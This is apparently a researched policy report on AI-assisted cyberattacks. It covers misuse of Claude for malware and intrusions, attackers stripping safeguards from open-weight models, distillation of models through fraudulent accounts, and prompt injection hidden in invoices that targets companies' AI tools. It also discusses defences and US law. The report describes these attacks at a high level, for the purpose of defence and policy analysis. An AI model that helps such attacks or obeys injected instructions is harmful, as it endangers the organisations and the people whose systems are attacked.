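Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% used it to help develop malicious software, and 65% to help disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a victim's network. The long, largely automated break-ins in Anthropic's case reports therefore look like exceptions, at least up to March.

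The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up scores for the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

Guru and colleagues say the scores show how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will work. The scores also don't measure how much Claude adds to an attacker's capability. An expert who attacks an important target may score highly even if they would have succeeded without Claude.

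They also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise. Suppose 200 higher-risk and 400 lower-risk attackers used Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic caught a fifth of each group in the first half, it would have banned 40 and 80, so 33% of the banned accounts would be higher-risk. If it then caught half of the higher-risk group but still only a fifth of the lower-risk group, it would have banned 100 and 80, and the higher-risk share would have risen to 56% even though the attackers had not changed.

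There is no evidence that detection improved by that much, and the researchers saw other changes that fit a real shift. In the second half, more people with low or middling skills used Claude during live operations. Requests to list the accounts on a victim's system became more common, and requests for help with phishing became less common. But the selection of accounts could also affect these trends, because the 832 include only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, and a busy intruder leaves more detail than someone who asks for one script.

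#### Whether skill matters

Skill had a weak correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and statistically accounted for about 8% of its variation (0.28 squared). Guru and colleagues conclude that skill is a weak predictor of how much an attacker gains from AI.

Cisco Talos read attackers' own logs and found almost the opposite. The attackers' existing skill largely determined their results. Much of the disagreement is probably because the two studies measured different things. Anthropic's score depends mainly on what people tried to do with the model and what harm could follow, while Talos could see how the work turned out. A novice who asks an agent to take over a network may look dangerous but be unable to fix the attempt when it goes wrong.

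### Rising numbers in Britain and Japan

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks. Martin reports that the agency had not found attackers exploiting any new weaknesses, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

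The agency nevertheless called the frameworks "an uplift in capability". They work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. They can find a forgotten key in minutes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The agents use old tools, but few human attackers would have had the patience to try all of them on every system.

The NCSC gave no figures. A rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't necessarily mean more attacks overall. If a gang that used to break into ten companies a month by hand now breaks into ten a month with ARTEX, there are ten more AI-assisted attacks each month but the same number of victims.

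Three weeks earlier, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, although the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The two findings are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI on old weaknesses while defenders were using it to find new ones.

Japan's figures avoid the problem with the British ones because they count breaches whether or not the attackers used AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At the spring rate, it would have received at most about 107 in 16 days, so something else must explain the other 700 or more.

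Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many. One break-in at a shared supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file reports, and companies may report more readily when breaches are in the news. Reports are also filed after the attacks they describe, so their dates don't show when the attacks happened. A sustained rise over several months, counting each supplier break-in once, would be much stronger evidence. Even so, an eightfold increase is hard to explain by reporting habits alone, and its timing fits what the NCSC saw in Britain.

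### Cheaper attacks, or more capable attackers

One common reading of this evidence is that AI makes attackers' existing methods cheaper and faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums up Anthropic's September cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", and NCSC chief Richard Horne says the danger is growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". The other common reading is that AI lets one person or a small group do things they otherwise couldn't.

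The first reading explains why the NCSC found no new weaknesses and why ordinary precautions still work. It also explains why most of the 832 accounts used Claude for jobs that programmers have always done for criminals, such as writing malicious software. It doesn't explain as well the lone hacktivist who targeted 42 organisations in a month, or the students in Changsha whose agents searched continuously for new flaws. One person could have used all the hacktivist's techniques by hand, but probably not against that many targets in a month.

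The second reading explains those cases well. An AI agent gives an intelligence service with a hundred specialists some extra labor, but it gives a person working alone something like a team. That reading doesn't explain the novices in the Talos logs, who had the same models and achieved little. The people who gain most may be those who already know roughly what to do but lack the time or staff to do it.

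The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because a large enough fall in cost changes who gets attacked. Suppose an attack on a small company has a 10% chance of success and would earn a criminal $20,000 if it worked. Each attempt brings in $2,000 on average. If each attempt takes $5,000 of a skilled hacker's time, the criminal loses $3,000 on average and will leave the company alone. If an AI agent can do the same work for $200, the criminal makes $1,800 on average. The same technique would then be profitable against thousands of companies that weren't worth attacking before.

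This argument has limits because someone still has to negotiate a ransom or sell the data, and prices may fall if many more criminals are selling. It also depends on cheap attempts succeeding as often as skilled ones, which may not be true with the noisy frameworks now in use.

Of the evidence, Zero Energy fits the first reading worst, because the Astra models did original research there. On 1 December, the day AISI published the result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in frontier models changed the calculation of risk for every organisation. A week earlier, the agency had played down the novelty of attacks. The two posts are consistent, because the November one was about what attackers were doing, mostly with cheap models, and the December one was about what the best models could do with their safeguards off.

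A breakdown of attacks by victim might show which reading is closer to the truth, though totals can't. Organisations that install updates promptly and protect their logins should see few extra break-ins if AI mainly makes known attacks easier to carry out, but more if small groups can now find and use new flaws.

### The NCSC's assessment to 2028

The table gives the NCSC's stated confidence in each judgement and the range of probabilities that the term it used usually covers. The judgements come from the agency's annual review, as Constantin and the NCSC report them, except for one from June, which appears in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

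| Judgement | Stated confidence | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| AI will act as a force multiplier, letting the same people achieve more | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
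| Attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 | Likely | 55–75% |
| AI will fundamentally change attackers' goals | Unlikely | 25–35% |

The NCSC is most confident in its vaguest judgement, that AI is a force multiplier, which is true of almost any useful tool. It is noticeably less confident in its judgement about exploiting old technology at scale, which is the most informative about uplift. None of the six judgements includes a figure for how much more attackers will achieve.

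The NCSC's record suggests that it predicts the direction of change correctly but may underestimate the speed. In January 2024 it expected AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods, which matches what investigators have since described. But the agency thought it highly likely that only attackers with resources such as good training data would manage more sophisticated uses. By the summer of 2025 a single extortionist was using Claude at almost every stage of a campaign against 17 organisations, without needing training data because Anthropic had already trained the model.

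AISI has also repeatedly had to revise its forecasts of models' cyber abilities upwards this year, according to Thesis9, and it had expected Zero Energy to challenge models for much longer than it did. The NCSC's forecasts for 2028 could turn out too cautious in the same way, particularly if a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra becomes free to download in 2027.

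## Defences and their limits

Each route to an advanced model calls for its own defence, and none of the defences is complete.

| Route | Main defence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or resold access | Detection of pooled accounts, bans, short-lived keys | Attackers who make few requests or have a steady supply of new accounts |
| Entry through a vendor | Logins that work only for the model under test | An insider whose job really does require the model |
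| Weight theft | Higher security levels and limits on outgoing data | Patient, well-equipped states, and any use of a copy that has already left |
| Distillation | Detection of coordinated questioning, hiding the model's reasoning | Answers the copier has already collected |
| Open-weight adaptation | None that works on the model itself | All private use |

There is no good defence against the last route, because nobody can recall published weights. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Hosting companies can watch for misuse on the machines they rent out, but otherwise potential victims have to protect themselves.

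### Finding and banning accounts

An account used to copy a model or attack a company may look like any other busy customer's, so developers compare accounts with one another. In the campaign it attributed to DeepSeek, Anthropic found accounts that sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods, a combination that would be rare among unrelated customers.

Attackers can hide some of these signs. Just Security describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its copying requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. Hackers are probably harder to catch than copiers because they need far fewer requests.

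A developer also can't ban everyone who looks suspicious. If a service has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to attackers, a detector that catches 90% of the attackers but also flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 attackers and 9,990 innocent customers. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers. Someone has to review the flagged accounts before closing them, which gives attackers time. Identity checks at sign-up would make replacement accounts more expensive, but they wouldn't stop an attacker who takes over a verified customer's account.

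Developers could catch more attackers by sharing data, since an attacker may split the work between several companies' models. *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*, from the aggregator theslop-news, reports that OpenAI shares such data through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But the companies are unsure how much antitrust law lets them share, and would like clearer guidance from the government.

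The best published sign that developers' measures work concerns the copying of models rather than hacking. The Business Times reported that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. If the claim is right, the safeguards helped delay a leading copier, but it comes from one unnamed person, and Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month.

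Zhou describes one of the new measures, which Anthropic calls "preserved thinking". A program that uses a hosted model normally sends the whole conversation with each request, so a user can rewrite earlier parts of it, perhaps to trick the model into revealing its reasoning. Anthropic now restricts such changes. eSecurity Planet reports that US agencies also recommend that developers alter a model's responses when they suspect malicious distillation. The copier would learn less, but a wrongly suspected customer might get worse answers without knowing why.

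Results against hackers are harder to measure because a developer can count the accounts it has banned, but not the attackers it missed or those who came back under another name.

### Vetted access for security professionals

Suppose someone gives a model the code of a login page and asks it to find a flaw and write a program that proves the flaw is real. A company's own tester would use that program to decide what to fix first and to check that the fix works, while an intruder would use it to get in. Both could make the request in exactly the same words, which is why Uren argues that the model's developer has to understand the user's intent.

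Strict refusals also block defenders, who use some of the same techniques as attackers. SecurityBrief lists security education, defensive programming and research into flaws among the work that ordinary safeguards can interrupt. An analyst with a suspicious program often has no source code and must take the compiled file apart to see what it does. Attackers do the same to find flaws in commercial products. After a refusal, an attacker can lie about being authorised or switch to a model that doesn't refuse, while an honest analyst may have to do the work by hand.

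In April 2026 OpenAI began to focus less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Users in the higher tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer security requests and could help analyse programs without their source code. OpenAI also gave the model to the US and British government testers, CAISI and AISI, to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. Anthropic has a similar scheme for verified defenders and blocks some requests outright, such as requests for help developing ransomware, according to notes on the website jc-aiwiki.

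Letting individuals apply is useful because volunteers maintain a lot of the free software that banks and governments depend on. But a person's name and job don't reliably predict what they will do. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed rewards from companies for reporting flaws, then extorted the same companies, could have offered those rewards as proof of honest research. One of the operators in Changsha had been an intern at a security company. Vetting would still make such people easier to investigate afterwards, because the developer would know who they were.

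### What potential victims can do

An organisation's own defences work the same way whichever model an attacker uses, so they are the main protection against attacks that use open-weight models. The FBI notice of 5 December 2026 includes advice on slowing attacks by AI agents.

#### Short-lived credentials

Anyone who finds a key that never expires can use it, even years later. The FBI recommends replacing permanent keys for programs and machines with tokens that expire quickly and allow only a specific task. With such tokens, the criminal who used one stolen AI key for about three weeks would have had to keep stealing new ones.

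Token expiry alone does less against fast attackers. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, used one stolen token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Narrow permissions would probably have helped more in that case, because it is hard to take over other systems with a token that can read only one folder.

#### Fewer systems on the internet

The FBI also tells organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and to list neglected systems, which ARTEX is good at finding. Staff should be able to reach administrative controls only from trusted networks.

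Taking forgotten systems offline helps more against AI agents than against human attackers. Suppose a company has 200 systems on the internet, each with an independent 1% chance of a weakness that would let an attacker in. A person with time to try 20 of them has about an 18% chance of finding a way in, while an agent that tries all 200 has about an 87% chance. If the company takes 150 of the systems offline, the agent's chance falls to about 40%, but the person's stays at about 18% because the remaining 50 are still more than one person can try.

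Agents also combine small faults quickly. An old test account, a reused password and a server with too many permissions may each look minor, but together they can give an attacker access to the customer database. The FBI advises organisations to start with the faults that lie on a path to something important, instead of following a standard severity ranking. It also recommends automated testing to find those paths before an attacker does.

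#### Automatic containment

If an intruder needs three hours to complete an attack and the security team takes four to respond, the response comes too late. The FBI therefore wants systems to cancel stolen logins and isolate affected machines automatically, and staff to then review what happened. This gives the attacker's agent less time to use what it finds. But a false alarm could lock out real employees or stop a production line.

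#### Human approval

Companies' AI tools read emails, invoices and customer requests, any of which can contain a prompt injection. The FBI says that a tool that reads such material must not be able to make payments or change records or settings without a person's approval. An attacker who sends 10,000 invoices containing prompt injections then needs a person to approve each payment. This protection depends on the approver reading each request, and a clerk who approves hundreds a day may stop reading them.

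#### How well the advice works

Reasonable evidence supports basic measures like these. For example, security software blocked ARTEX attempts, and a password kept Claude out of the water utility's industrial systems in Monterrey.

However, attackers still break into large, well-funded organisations. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for automated security testing with a DeepSeek model. It is not clear which of the FBI's measures the banks had in place, so the case is weak evidence of how well those measures work.

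### Why defenders can't use agents as freely

Defenders have AI agents too, but Dave Chismon argues in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* that they can't yet use them the way attackers do. An attacker usually loses very little when an attempt fails, but a defender's agent works on the live systems it is meant to protect. Martin reports that a bad update or firewall rule there can shut down the business as thoroughly as an attack.

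Errors by AI agents can do more harm to defenders than to attackers. Suppose each side's agents take 1,000 actions a day. If the attacker's agents succeed 1% of the time, the attacker gets ten successes. If the defender's agents are right 99% of the time, they still make ten mistakes, any of which could cut off staff or customers. The defender also has more trouble telling whether an action worked, since a quiet network may be safe or may contain an undetected intruder. Chismon concludes that a person must weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

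The NCSC suggests judging whether an action is safe to automate by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Cancelling one program's token does fairly well on these criteria, because it affects only that program and staff can issue another token within minutes. Disconnecting a hospital's whole network does badly. Organisations can follow both the NCSC's advice and the FBI's advice to contain attacks automatically if they automate the first kind of action and leave the second to people.

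Chismon's argument also applies more to fixing flaws than to finding them. A company can let an agent attack a copy of its software without breaking anything important, and a working exploit is as clear a signal there as it would be for an intruder. The company also has the source code and a map of its own network, which an outsider usually lacks. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists strengthening systems and improving threat detection among the ways AI could help defenders. Much of the defenders' disadvantage comes afterwards, when someone has to install a fix on machines that people are using.

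Better test copies of real networks would reduce that disadvantage by letting agents try fixes there first, and so would systems that can quickly undo a change. Britain is planning a national system called Cyber Shield, in which some agents would look for weaknesses and others would defend against attacks in real time. It will need AI that is reliable and can explain its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. Computer Weekly reports that the agents would not necessarily need human intervention.

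Chismon admits that making autonomous defence safe enough to use is an unsolved problem. For now, he advises organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts, and to keep improving their security by traditional means.

### Laws, sanctions and proposals

#### Prosecutions and seizures

Prosecutors can use existing laws to charge someone who breaks into a company or uses a stolen key. Some recent American cases have concerned what people did with AI or who received the hardware. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges over an alleged $129 million fraud against companies. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concerned servers allegedly diverted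 to China. Linwei Ding's conviction for stealing Google's trade secrets is closer to a case of model theft.

Prosecuting suspects is difficult mainly because many live in countries that won't extradite them. Police can still seize criminals' servers, but the effect may not last. Uren cites Operation Endgame, an international campaign against services that criminals use. It disrupted Bumblebee, a program that delivers other malware, in May 2024, but Bumblebee was back by October. Another target, SystemBC, returned within three months. But the security company Proofpoint found that such operations delay criminals and make sellers more careful about whom they deal with. Action against illicit resellers of AI would probably have similar results, since a reseller can rebuild a gateway but has to win back its customers.

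#### Sanctions and bills on distillation

By June 2026 a US government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the country's trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). By mid-October it had still not listed any developer over distillation. The list also has a limited effect on this problem, because it restricts what a firm can buy from the United States, not what it publishes. Zhipu, for example, released GLM-5.3 while on the list.

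In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, arguing in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that it would allow more time to develop American models safely. Such a law would be hard to enforce against a laboratory in China that buys its access through resellers.

A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. One sponsor, Pat Harrigan, fears that rivals will stay six to 12 months behind American developers by copying them for 5% to 10% of the cost, then overtake them. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack in a way that excludes legitimate sharing between developers, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*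 (Johnson, 2026). The guidance may add little for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which already look for these attacks. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

#### Chip export controls

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

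A trillion-parameter model needs 16 such chips, so a Chinese company could run about 47 copies and stay under the limit. The rule therefore constrains the training of large models, not hackers who rent a server or two. It could still affect hackers indirectly. The Business Times reports that the rule may delay GLM-5.5 until 2027, and if Z.ai planned to publish the weights, hackers would get the model later too.

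The main objection is that the rule also burdens other customers. It adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for some American companies. There are also doubts about how the government wrote it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, although the bureau issued it. A think-tank fellow quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had never seen that happen before. The government is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

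The same rule formally ended a January 2025 export classification for AI model weights, though stealing weights is still a crime. The change probably has little practical effect, because the government had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework that included the classification.

#### Restrictions on Chinese open-weight models

In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from all federal civilian agencies' IT systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The House committees' November report goes further and recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. It compares the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which spread through American networks before Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.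 The report cites Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as companies that use such models, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

These measures may protect users from hidden flaws or from depending on a foreign supplier. They do almost nothing to stop attackers, who can download the same models and ignore American purchasing rules. Some defenders would also lose a cheap model that they can run privately.

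The committees also want the United States to build its own open-weight models, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on legislation to promote them. These would give companies an alternative to Chinese models, but attackers could use them just as well if they were equally capable and their safeguards were equally easy to remove.

#### Security rules for developers

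A few binding rules cover developers' security. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and the computers they run on. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that includes how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law sets a technical security level like RAND's, so a developer could comply and still be unable to stop a well-equipped state.

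Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. An important objection to the draft is that the override could remove California's requirement without replacing it with an equally specific one.

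A House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could stop an attack that depends on a hosted model, but not one that uses a stolen or downloaded copy.
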